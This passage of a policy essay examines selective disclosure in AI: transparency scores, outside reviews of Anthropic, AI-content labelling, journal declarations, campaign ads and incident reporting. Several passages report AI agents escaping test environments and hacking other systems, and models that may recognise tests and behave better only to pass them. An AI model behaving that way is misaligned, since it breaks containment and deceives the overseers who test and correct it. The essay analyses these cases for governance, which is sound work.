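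METR had more access for a second project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The same fear is central to Ding's model. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material.

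That right is valuable because it lets readers know that redacted evidence exists, that a reviewer saw it, and which conclusions depend on it, none of which they could learn from an ordinary model card. However, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, and the public has no way to judge.

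In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the earlier February edition, the reviewers didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

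Anthropic has also volunteered some unflattering facts. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses several, including a production training run in which the company directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour, and a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures don't fit a simple account in which developers publish good news and hide bad news. Economists' models that include reputational motives fit somewhat better, since a company that wants people to believe its reassurances has reason to admit some failures.

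Criticism from outside reviewers makes Anthropic look worse than a company that lets no reviewers in. A journalist who counted reviewers' critical findings would find several about Anthropic and perhaps none about a developer that has never shown an outsider an internal document. The amount of known bad news is therefore a poor guide to risk, as is the amount of disclosure.

### Why a transparency score can't stand in for risk

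Testing for adverse selection means checking whether risky developers disclose less. This requires a measure of risk separate from the Index, which measures disclosure. Treating low scorers as the risky developers would assume the relationship being tested.

Only 17 of the Index's 100 indicators concern risks, safeguards built into the model, or monitoring after release. A company gets as much credit for disclosing its water use as for publishing the results of its risk tests. Writer scored twice as high as OpenAI overall but met fewer of the indicators on risks.

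Companies with the same score can also pose very different dangers. Midjourney and xAI both scored 14, but Midjourney makes an image generator and xAI makes a general-purpose language model. The two products are unlikely to be equally useful for a cyberattack or for making fake photographs.

IBM may have scored 95 partly because its models pose little risk. It told the researchers that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, a tiny sum for a frontier developer. IBM has few secrets that OpenAI would want, and its risk tests are unlikely to find anything alarming. If small, fairly harmless models are the easiest to be open about, developers of safer models will disclose more even if no company is trying to hide a danger.

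Safety scores have a related problem, because a company with better policies than its competitors doesn't necessarily have models that do less harm, especially if more people use those models for more important things. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an index for which seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic came first and led in five of the six areas. The same experts criticised the company for "questionable military engagements".

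Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or has only taught it to pass the tests. Even if a developer disclosed everything it knew about this danger, outsiders would still be unsure how large it is.

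### What a proper test would need

Edelman's study of privacy seals and King and Lenox's study of chemical firms used data on the conduct of both members and non-members. A test for adverse selection in AI disclosure schemes needs a measure of risk that covers developers inside and outside them and doesn't depend on what those developers choose to disclose.

The measure should also date from before each developer decided whether to join. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a scheme attracted developers that were already careful or caused developers to become careful. The measure should cover one kind of harm at a time, as the example of Midjourney and xAI suggests.

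Running the same tests on every public model is the most practical option. Researchers could measure how much each model helps with a cyberattack and how easily a user can get past its safeguards, then weight the results by the number of users. This would work equally well for a developer that publishes nothing. But it would miss models that a company uses only internally, which account for part of the risk that Anthropic's report covers. Models that recognise a test and behave better during it would also appear safer than they are.

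Estimates of training compute are available even for many secretive developers, but they indicate only what a model might be able to do. Two developers with equally powerful models may differ greatly in how well they guard against misuse.

Frontier developers have the most dangerous capabilities and also sign most of the pledges, so a simple comparison would probably show that signatories are riskier than other companies. That comparison is useful for calculating how much of the total risk a scheme covers. To find out whether careless companies stay away, researchers would need to compare developers whose models are about equally capable, much as King and Lenox compared similar factories.

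Even with a perfect measure, researchers would have few companies to study. In a sample of 13, like the one in the Index, the correlation between risk and disclosure would have to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so quite serious adverse selection could go undetected. Testing several models from each company would help less than it seems, because models from the same developer tend to share strengths and faults.

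Government testers may be in the best position to start checking whether the developers that disclose least have the most to hide. Under the agreements of May 2026, US officials can already examine unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Google submitted a report to the Index, Microsoft declined to, and xAI tied for last place. Officials could compare what they find with what each company disclosed, though three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

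## Who labels AI-generated content

A few dozen companies train large AI models, but millions of people use those models to make pictures, songs, videos and text. The Transparency Index could ask 23 developers for a report, but nobody can ask everyone who posts a video. Labelling schemes therefore rely on the content's creator, the company whose software they used, or the platform that hosts it.

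### Three ways to label

The simplest method is for creators to disclose that they used AI. YouTube requires them to disclose altered or synthetic media, and Meta has required labels on Facebook and Instagram since early 2024 (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026, *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*). X, Reddit and Bluesky have no such requirement. Even where disclosure is required, creators who don't disclose face a penalty only if the platform notices, so disclosure is still largely voluntary.

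The software that makes the content can instead mark the file, either with a watermark or with a signed provenance record. The record lists which tool made the file and what edits followed, and a cryptographic signature lets other software check that nobody has changed it. This takes the decision away from ordinary users, who may not know the mark is there. But the software company has to choose to add the mark, and the platform has to choose to look for it and tell viewers. Users can also pick a different tool. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often switch off the watermark, and a screenshot of a picture doesn't include the original's provenance record.

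Finally, the platform can run a detector, which needs no cooperation from the creator. But Wu and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which the best detectors were often less than 80% accurate. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time and 100 of every 1,000 uploads are AI-generated. It flags 80 of those, along with 180 of the 900 others, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. A platform can avoid this by flagging only the clearest cases, but then it misses more of the AI content.

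Someone who used AI to improve the sky in a holiday video loses little by saying so. But a person who fakes a politician's confession needs viewers to believe it, so they won't label it, will look for a tool that leaves no mark, and may keep editing the video until it gets past the detector.

### What it costs to admit using AI

Honest people also have a reason not to disclose AI use, because disclosure can make others trust them less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently put less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) puts the number of participants at more than 5,000. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed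 AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate also trusted disclosers less, but the drop was smaller.

Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. This gives people some reason to be honest, but only if they are likely to get caught. If admitting AI use reduces an audience's trust by 20% and exposure reduces it by 30%, hiding it preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds.

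Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), attribute the trust penalty to a feeling that work should come from a person. Disclosure makes the work seem less typical, the worker less committed and the result less authentic. They warn that disclosure can put people who follow the rules at a disadvantage, even when their work is just as good, and encourage people to hide their AI use. Reimann thinks the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal. It may also depend on how AI is used. Wu and colleagues cite a study of voice cloning in which disclosure didn't always reduce trust.

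### A model of who discloses

Wu and colleagues model a platform that chooses between two regimes. In one, it labels whatever AI content its detector catches and punishes nobody. In the other, it requires creators to disclose AI use and penalises those it catches hiding it. Creators can then make their content by hand, use AI openly, or use it secretly. Their profits are:

by hand: (1 − r) − c
AI, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc
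AI, concealed: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

The platform's share of revenue is r, the cost of making content by hand is c, and δ is the fraction of that cost that remains when a creator uses AI. AI content has quality v, compared with 1 for handmade content. The detector catches AI content with probability β. Labelled content keeps a fraction f of its value, and f is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across creators because audiences differ in how much they mind AI. If the detector catches content that a creator tried to pass off as handmade, the content loses a further share of its value, leaving a fraction k, and the creator pays a penalty based on p.

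Suppose a handmade video earns $1,000, of which the platform keeps 30%, and costs $500 to make. The detector catches 60% of AI videos, and k is 0.8. These match the values that Wu and colleagues use in their own illustrations. Suppose also that AI cuts the cost to $360 and makes videos 10% better. With no penalty, three creators with different audiences would earn:

| Value that labelled AI content keeps | By hand | AI, disclosed | AI, concealed |
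|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | $25 | $133 |
| 75% | $200 | $218 | $225 |
| 90% | $200 | $333 | $281 |

Of all creators, 68% work by hand, 23% use AI and disclose it, and 9% use AI and conceal it. Those who disclose have the audiences that mind AI least, so the viewers who care most about AI see the fewest honest labels.

In this example, a penalty of $28 is enough to end concealment. About 27% of creators then use AI, and all of them disclose it. Without the disclosure rule, 45% would use it, and because the detector misses some of their work, 18% of all videos would be AI-generated but unlabelled. The rule raises the platform's income per video from about $293 to $296, but creators' average profit falls from $248 to $229. Some of them go back to working by hand, which costs more.

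"Optimal" in the paper's title refers to the platform's profit. The platform gains from the rule because it bears part of the revenue loss when viewers discover AI use, but doesn't share in the creators' cost savings. It therefore wants creators with sceptical audiences to use less AI.

A disclosure rule stops benefiting the platform when AI gets good enough. If AI videos are 50% better than handmade ones, the platform's best penalty is about $121, and 21% of creators still conceal their AI use. A penalty large enough to stop them would also deter some creators from using AI, and the platform would lose good videos. Dropping the rule raises the platform's income from about $324 to $335 per video.

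With these costs, the disclosure rule is profitable only when AI quality is between 0.8 and 1.2. Below 0.8 nobody uses AI, so the rule changes nothing. Wu and colleagues write that disclosure is counterproductive when AI quality is low, but their equations don't support this, because the rule is already profitable at the lowest quality at which anyone uses AI.

Platforms may also not want better detectors. In the model, once AI content is valuable enough, detecting more of it lowers the platform's profit under either regime, because viewers value content less when they know it is AI-generated.

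These creators all want an audience, and none is trying to deceive anyone about facts. Suppose instead that someone spends $10 making a fake video that is worth $1,000 to them if people believe it and nothing if it carries a label. With a 60% chance of detection, they gain $390 on average by posting it without a label. The $28 penalty that made every ordinary creator honest would reduce this to $373. The penalty would have to reach $650 to deter the faker, who may be using a throwaway account and never pay.

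### Declarations in journal articles

Academic journals provide the best data on who declares AI use, because many have asked authors to do so since 2023. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 75,172 papers published since then and found that only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. The paper estimated from word patterns that AI use was about 40 times as common as disclosure.

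Such estimates apply to groups of papers and can mistake formulaic or non-native English for AI text. They also can't distinguish an author who had AI polish the grammar from one who had it write the argument.

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal with a disclosure policy. The detector flagged 195 articles as containing more than 10% AI text, and only six of those (3.1%) disclosed it. Some flags must be wrong, because the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before ChatGPT existed. If it wrongly flagged 1% of all articles, the disclosure rate among real cases would still be only about 5%. The detector didn't flag nine other articles that disclosed AI writing help, perhaps because their authors had used so little.

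Authors disclose AI use more often when asked directly. According to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), 3.7% of engineering articles published in 2025 disclosed AI use. The figure was 7.0% at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration in the manuscript, but 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley, and zero at two chemical societies. Having a policy seems to make little difference on its own. In He and Bu's sample, two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with AI policies, which is close to the share of all the journals they studied that had one (about 70%).

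Most researchers who don't disclose their AI use don't seem to be hiding anything they consider serious. In a survey for *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, 75 of 110 researchers who used AI said they hadn't disclosed it. Of those 75, 60% said their use was too minor to disclose, and 56% didn't think disclosure was necessary. Only 16% said they were worried about how it would look, though people with that worry may be less willing to admit it.

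Other researchers would use AI for more than spell-checking without disclosing it. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done so but would be willing to.

Journals miss nearly all AI use, but this is weak evidence of adverse selection, because the low disclosure rate mostly reflects people who didn't think their AI use mattered. A fraudster who invents a whole paper has every reason not to declare it. To show adverse selection, though, researchers would have to compare disclosure rates for fabricated research and harmless editing.

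### Political advertisements

Deception is a more obvious concern in elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026, ahead of the US midterms. More than 70% didn't disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

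The true share is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), an earlier count from September, explains that the researchers found advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for AI visuals. These methods easily find advertisements with disclaimers but may miss those with subtle AI footage and no disclaimer.

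In September, 31% of the 164 advertisements then on the list had a disclaimer, but these accounted for only 22% of the spending, which is a rough guide to how many people see an advertisement. Campaigns therefore spent about 60% more on the average advertisement without a disclaimer than on the average one with a disclaimer.

The AI content ranged from stock footage, such as a handshake, to imitations of real candidates. Ken Paxton's campaign for a Texas Senate seat showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue that the real Talarico never gave. The totals combine both kinds, so they can't be used to tell whether campaigns were less likely to label deceptive content.

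Some campaigns leave out AI labels even where state law requires them. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes a video for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, with AI-generated versions of his opponent and the mayor of New York City. The campaign disclosed in small text throughout the video that it had paid for it, but not that the video used AI. The state Democratic Party has filed a complaint.

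### When the platform does the labelling

The music streaming service Deezer detects and labels AI-generated music, so uploaders can't avoid the label by not disclosing their use of AI. A streaming service has its own reason to look for AI-generated music, because someone could collect royalties from it by uploading thousands of AI-generated songs. The model by Wu and colleagues suggests that a video platform has less reason to look if it earns advertising money from popular AI clips.

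Under self-disclosure, AI music goes unlabeled because its creator didn't want a label, whereas a detector misses music that doesn't resemble its training data, for example because it came from a new generator or mixes AI vocals with real instruments. Wu and colleagues note that detectors need continual retraining. People determined to avoid a label will look for ways to evade the detector, but it will label music from those who forgot to declare it or thought declaring it wasn't worth the trouble.

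Platform labels also treat honest and dishonest users alike. A musician who openly experiments with AI gets the same label as someone who uploads fake songs for royalties. This is fairer to the honest musician than voluntary labeling, because a dishonest competitor can't avoid the trust penalty by staying silent. However, listeners can't use the label to tell which of them is cheating.

### What people conclude from a missing label

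Partial labelling may make unlabelled content more believable. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. When they put warnings on some false news headlines, people became more likely to believe the ones without warnings. A reader may assume that somebody checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong.

When fact-checkers mark some headlines as false, it is partly reasonable for readers to trust the unmarked ones a little more. Suppose 20 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers mark ten of the false ones at random. The share of unmarked headlines that are false falls from 20% to 11%. But readers will also put more trust in the ten false headlines that the fact-checkers missed.

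AI labels can mislead viewers who treat a missing label as a sign of honesty, because the creators who apply labels are not a random group. Suppose 70 of 100 videos are ordinary recordings, 20 are harmless AI videos and ten are AI fakes meant to deceive. If all the harmless AI users label their videos and none of the deceivers do, 80 videos have no label, and ten of those are deceptive fakes. The chance that an unlabelled video is AI-generated falls from 30% to 12.5%, but the chance that it is a deceptive fake rises from 10% to 12.5%.

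There is little evidence that AI labels cause the implied truth effect, in which unlabelled content gains credibility. Pennycook and colleagues tested fact-checking warnings that a claim is false, whereas an AI label only indicates how someone made the content. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sietsema and colleagues of news labels resembling food nutrition labels, which found that unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility and that the labels' effect depended on readers' politics and how they thought. The effect is a plausible risk of AI labels, but it is too early to assume that every labelling scheme causes it.

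Viewers could also become too suspicious. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that voters may decide they can't believe anything. A politician could then dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, and the lack of a label wouldn't help prove it was real.

### Labels for honest users

Defenders of labels reply that labels can be useful without catching liars. Some viewers want to know whether a person painted a picture, even if nobody is trying to fool them. A journal editor can ask an author who declares AI use how they checked the text. An explicit declaration that no AI was used also gives critics a claim to test, much as a public pledge does.

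This is a good argument for offering labels, but honest users are currently trusted less when they use them. Platforms could reduce this loss of trust by asking everyone the same question at upload, so that a declaration looks like a routine step rather than a confession. Elsevier's declaration rate suggests that asking helps, though it is still only 7%. The experiments suggest that some loss of trust would remain, since trust fell even when disclosure was compulsory.

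Honest users gain more from proving that something is real. A news photographer whose camera signs each picture can show where it came from and that nobody has altered it since. Unlike an AI label, this signature makes the picture more credible, so people with genuine pictures want it. The incentives resemble those in the unravelling argument, where sellers with the best goods disclose first.

A missing signature is useful evidence that a picture is fake only if most genuine pictures are signed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pictures are genuine and 100 are fake. If photographers sign 5% of the genuine ones, the share of unsigned pictures that are fake rises only from 10% to 10.5%. If they sign 90%, it rises to 53%, and viewers have good reason to be suspicious. Until most genuine pictures are signed, a signature can protect a newspaper's own photographs, but an unsigned picture could easily be a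 genuine snapshot from an old phone.

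## Which AI incidents get reported

A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, failed to notice them, or kept them quiet. Reported incidents are a selected sample, because only some organisations report, and those that do report only some events.

Suppose firm A has 10 incidents, detects nine and reports eight. Firm B has 40, detects ten and reports two.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
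| Incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Detected | 9 | 10 |
| Reported | 8 | 2 |
| Share of incidents reported | 80% | 5% |

Anyone who counts reports will think A is four times as dangerous as B, when B actually has four times as many incidents.

Most of the missing incidents went unreported because nobody noticed them, although B looks dishonest. If B reported everything it detected, the public would hear about ten of its incidents instead of two, and 30 would still be unknown. Across the two firms, 40 incidents go unreported. The firms don't know about 31 of these, so offering immunity for disclosure can't get those 31 reported.

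If customers and officials judge firms by the number of incidents they report, a firm that pays for better monitoring gets a worse public record. Firms then have a reason to monitor less, much as some developers have a reason not to run safety tests.

To measure how much is missing, researchers have to find incidents that nobody reported. They have done this much better in other industries than in AI.

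### Harm in hospitals

The clearest measurement is in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits American public health programmes. Investigators took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and doctors reviewed 420 of them in detail. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The investigators then asked the hospitals whether their own reporting systems had recorded these events.

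The hospitals, all of which had reporting systems, provided information on 293 events. Staff had reported only 40 of them, or 14%. They had reported two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability, or 11%. These rates are too close to suggest that staff were hiding the worst cases, but serious harm wasn't noticeably more likely to be reported either.

Hospital administrators mostly attributed the missing reports to confusion about what staff should report. They thought staff hadn't regarded 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, while catheter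 infections develop slowly and are common.

These explanations are administrators' guesses about events two years earlier, and an administrator might rather admit to a misunderstanding than a cover-up. Some hospitals may also have withheld reports from the investigators for fear of lawsuits, so the true share could be somewhat above 14%.

A second investigation by the same office supports the view that hospitals overlook harm more than they hide it. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* estimated that 12% of events met state reporting requirements, but that hospitals had reported only 1% of events to the states. Hospitals had not recorded most of the reportable events even in their own systems.

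Under-reporting also affects which problems get fixed. Administrators worried that it drew money towards preventing falls rather than harms that are harder to spot, such as blood clots. Some also found their figures hard to interpret, since a rise in reports could mean either more harm or better reporting.

### What polluters confess

A company that reports itself to a regulator usually risks more than a nurse who reports a fall to a colleague. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make self-reporting more attractive by offering to waive the punitive part of the fine for firms that found a violation through systematic audits, disclosed it promptly and corrected it.

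*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed under this policy with violations that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of the others. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 for one that the agency found and resolved out of court.

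Part of the difference comes from the design of the policy, which excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. Inspectors also look for pollution in particular, so 17% isn't the share of paperwork violations among all violations. But disclosed violations tended to be milder even among violations of the same rule. Pfaff and Sanchirico could compare average fines for eight of the sections of law that firms most often disclosed breaking, and fines were lower for disclosed violations in six of them.

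The discount itself may explain much of this. The agency waived the punitive part of a fine but still charged firms for whatever they had saved by breaking the law. Let F be the total fine, x the punitive share, and p the chance that inspectors would find the violation anyway. A firm that discloses pays F(1 − x), while one that stays silent expects to pay pF. It therefore gains by disclosing if

x > 1 − p

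The punitive share of GTE's fine was 98%, so disclosing was worthwhile if the company thought it had more than a 2% chance of getting caught. For a factory that saved a lot of money by not replacing a filter, only half the fine might be punitive, and it would disclose only if it thought the chance of getting caught was more than 50%. Doubling all fines wouldn't change either decision, because it would double both what a company pays if it discloses and what it expects to pay if it doesn't.

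Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest other reasons. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find, and a firm that admits to illegal pollution may face private lawsuits. A firm might also confess to trivial violations to distract the agency from a serious one. They can't tell from their data which reason matters most.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that the authorities caught. The companies that disclosed were larger and tended to report paperwork violations.

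### Whether firms that report improve

A minor disclosure may still be a good sign about the firm that makes it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations to the EPA with facilities in the same industries that had the same recent history of inspections, violations and enforcement, for a total sample of 19,986.

After disclosing, facilities had about 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, than the comparison would predict. The reduction was 23% among facilities with clean records. Among those with recent violations it was only 7%, which could easily be chance. Inspectors also visited the disclosing facilities 17% less often, but the drop was not significant for those with poor records. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) concludes that firms that disclosed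 did improve and that the lighter scrutiny was justified.

However, the facilities reported their own accidental releases, and some may have reported less thoroughly once inspectors came less often. A new manager might also decide both to disclose old violations and to repair the tanks, in which case the disclosure didn't cause the improvement. This second problem hardly matters to an inspector deciding where to go next, because the disclosure is a useful sign whether or not it caused the improvement.

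The findings of the two EPA studies are largely compatible. The violations firms disclosed were a poor guide to what was going wrong, but disclosure itself helped to identify well-run facilities, at least among those with clean records. If AI is similar, an official who counts every incident report against the developer will often penalise the wrong developers. But the EPA could check disclosures against its own inspection records, and no equivalent records exist for most AI developers.

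### Why pilots report

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that the airline discussed only internally. The incident foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 about six weeks later. The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach other airlines.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. The aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and is not allowed to reveal who sent a report. NASA's staff can phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original.

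Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the case meets the conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years, and must have sent the report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it.

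These protections seem to work. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million reports, and NASA had issued over 7,000 safety alerts about problems such as confusing runway markings.

The FAA advises against using the reports to work out trends or how common different problems are, and the 22-fold increase in reports doesn't mean flying became 22 times as dangerous. Some people don't know about the reporting system, and some groups have more reason to use it than others. The immunity offered for reporting also affects which events come in, because it gives pilots who fear punishment an extra reason to report. NASA generally doesn't investigate whether a report is accurate. Even a complete count would have to be compared with the amount of flying. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020,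 presumably because the pandemic grounded so many planes.

Because these reports don't provide rates, nobody can use them to rank airlines, so an airline whose pilots report a lot doesn't look worse than one whose pilots report little. Firm A in the earlier example would have nothing to fear from such a system, but officials couldn't use it to find firm B.

### How AI incidents become public

The AI Incident Database relies largely on journalism. People submit news articles about harms involving AI, and editors group articles about the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to search the news for such events. Neither needs the developer's cooperation, which removes one source of selection, but relying on news coverage adds others.

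A harm reaches a press-based database only if somebody notices it, realises that AI was involved and tells a journalist, and the journalist thinks it is worth a story. If each of these four steps happened half the time, only about 6% of harms would reach the database.

Reporting an AI incident is easier for some victims than for others. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues mention lawsuits over wrongly denied insurance claims, dangerous conversations with chatbots and price-fixing in rental markets. Those plaintiffs suspected that software had harmed them, but a job applicant rejected by a model may never learn that a model was involved.

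Journalists also prefer what is new. Hospital staff often didn't report harms that happened all the time, and journalists probably do the same, so coverage of a type of AI failure may fall just as the failure becomes common. They are usually more likely to cover a mistake by a famous chatbot than the same mistake by an obscure one. When someone uses an open-weight model to commit fraud, the victim may be unable to find out which model was used.

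Press-based databases are good for learning what kinds of harm occur but poor for comparing developers. They also miss nearly everything that happens inside companies. Employees could submit reports, but Gailmard and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database offers them no formal protections.

### When developers report themselves

Some of the most serious known incidents happened during testing, and the public knows about them because developers disclosed them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked into other systems.

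The Next Web reported that by mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month. It isn't clear whether the law covers what happened, since some lawyers argue that a research exemption applies to such testing.

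Other developers will presumably notice that the two companies that reported their incidents are under investigation, while a developer that had a similar incident and didn't report it, or never detected it, is not being investigated. That could make them less willing to report their own incidents.

The effect may not be large. When an agent breaks into somebody else's system, the owner may discover it and trace it back to the developer, who would then have to explain both the incident and the silence. Regulators also can't reasonably ignore a break-in just because the company responsible disclosed it. The deterrent to reporting is likely to be stronger for incidents that no outsider could discover, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Reports of these near misses would be very useful to other developers, but a company can keep them quiet at little risk.

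Known incidents may therefore overrepresent those that had outside witnesses. They may also come disproportionately from developers with good monitoring, since developers cannot report incidents they do not detect.

### Proposals for AI incident reporting

Gailmard and colleagues studied 11 American reporting systems, mostly in medicine, transport and cybersecurity, and proposed a mixed system for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events. Reports of less serious harms would be voluntary and could come from developers, users or companies that build on the models. Existing reporting systems would take AI cases where possible, so a failure in an AI medical device would go to the regulator that already handles medical devices.

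They want the compulsory list to be narrow at first because vague or broad rules produce too many trivial reports. The hospital evidence supports having a list, since staff reported falls, which they had been clearly trained to report, but missed many ambiguous events. The inspector general also recommended a list. But a list directs attention to known harms, and one argument for AI incident reporting is that it might reveal harms nobody expected. People would have to report those through the voluntary part of the system.

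Gailmard and colleagues designed their proposal for systems already in use, so it might not cover agents that escape during testing. Extending it to tests would be sensible, though a developer that tests more would then have more incidents to report.

Whether companies report incidents voluntarily depends on what happens to those that do, so many proposals include a safe harbour. The experience of the EPA and the aviation system suggests that waiving fines isn't enough. Suppose a developer has had an incident that outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering. If it becomes public, lawsuits and lost customers will cost the developer $30 million, and a regulator will fine it another $10 million.

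| What the developer does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stays silent | $8 million |
| Reports publicly, with the fine waived | $30 million |
| Reports confidentially, but still pays the fine | $16 million |
| Reports confidentially, with the fine waived | $6 million |

The developer gains from reporting only if it gets both confidentiality and immunity, as pilots do. With immunity alone, it would report publicly only if the chance of discovery were above 75%. This threshold follows from the EPA formula, because the fine makes up a quarter of the total cost.

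Confidentiality is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have sent a given report, but perhaps five companies could have trained a given AI system, so competitors will still be able to identify the company if its name is removed. A rival could learn how far ahead the reporting company is, as in Ding's model. The reporting body might have to publish general warnings and keep the details confidential.

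A regulator also can't waive a private lawsuit or another country's fine. Lawmakers can limit private lawsuits, and some American drug and vaccine reporting systems protect voluntary reporters from civil suits. For AI, lawmakers could encourage reporting by barring claimants from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving victims free to seek compensation using other evidence. But Gailmard and colleagues warn that voluntary systems with such protections still miss many events.

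Safe harbours usually exclude the worst conduct, since a company shouldn't be able to escape punishment for deliberate or repeated harm by reporting it. The aviation system excludes accidents and crimes, and the EPA excluded serious harm. But these exclusions mean that safe harbours do least to encourage reports of severe events. They are better suited to near misses and honest mistakes, which is an argument for treating severe events separately, as Gailmard and colleagues propose.

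None of this would help with incidents that developers fail to detect. For those, outside reviewers could copy the inspector general's method. They would read a random sample of a developer's agent logs, count the incidents they found, and check how many the developer had already recorded and reported. If they found that firm A had reported 80% of its incidents and firm B 5%, dividing A's 8 reports and B's 2 by those rates would give the true numbers, 10 and 40. In practice, the estimate for B would be rough unless the sample was large, and reviewers would miss some incidents too. But the correction would stop A from looking worse than B just because A had searched harder for incidents.

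## Would mandatory disclosure reach those who stay out?

A law can make a developer disclose only if it covers that developer and the penalty for breaking it outweighs the burden of complying. The American Enterprise Institute reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency and incident-reporting laws for the most capable models. The European Union has rules for a wider group. These laws cover several large companies that sign some voluntary pledges but not others. They do much less about small developers, models anyone can download, and incidents in which nobody gets hurt.

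### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million the year before. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which can go in a system card. Frontier developers with less revenue need only publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

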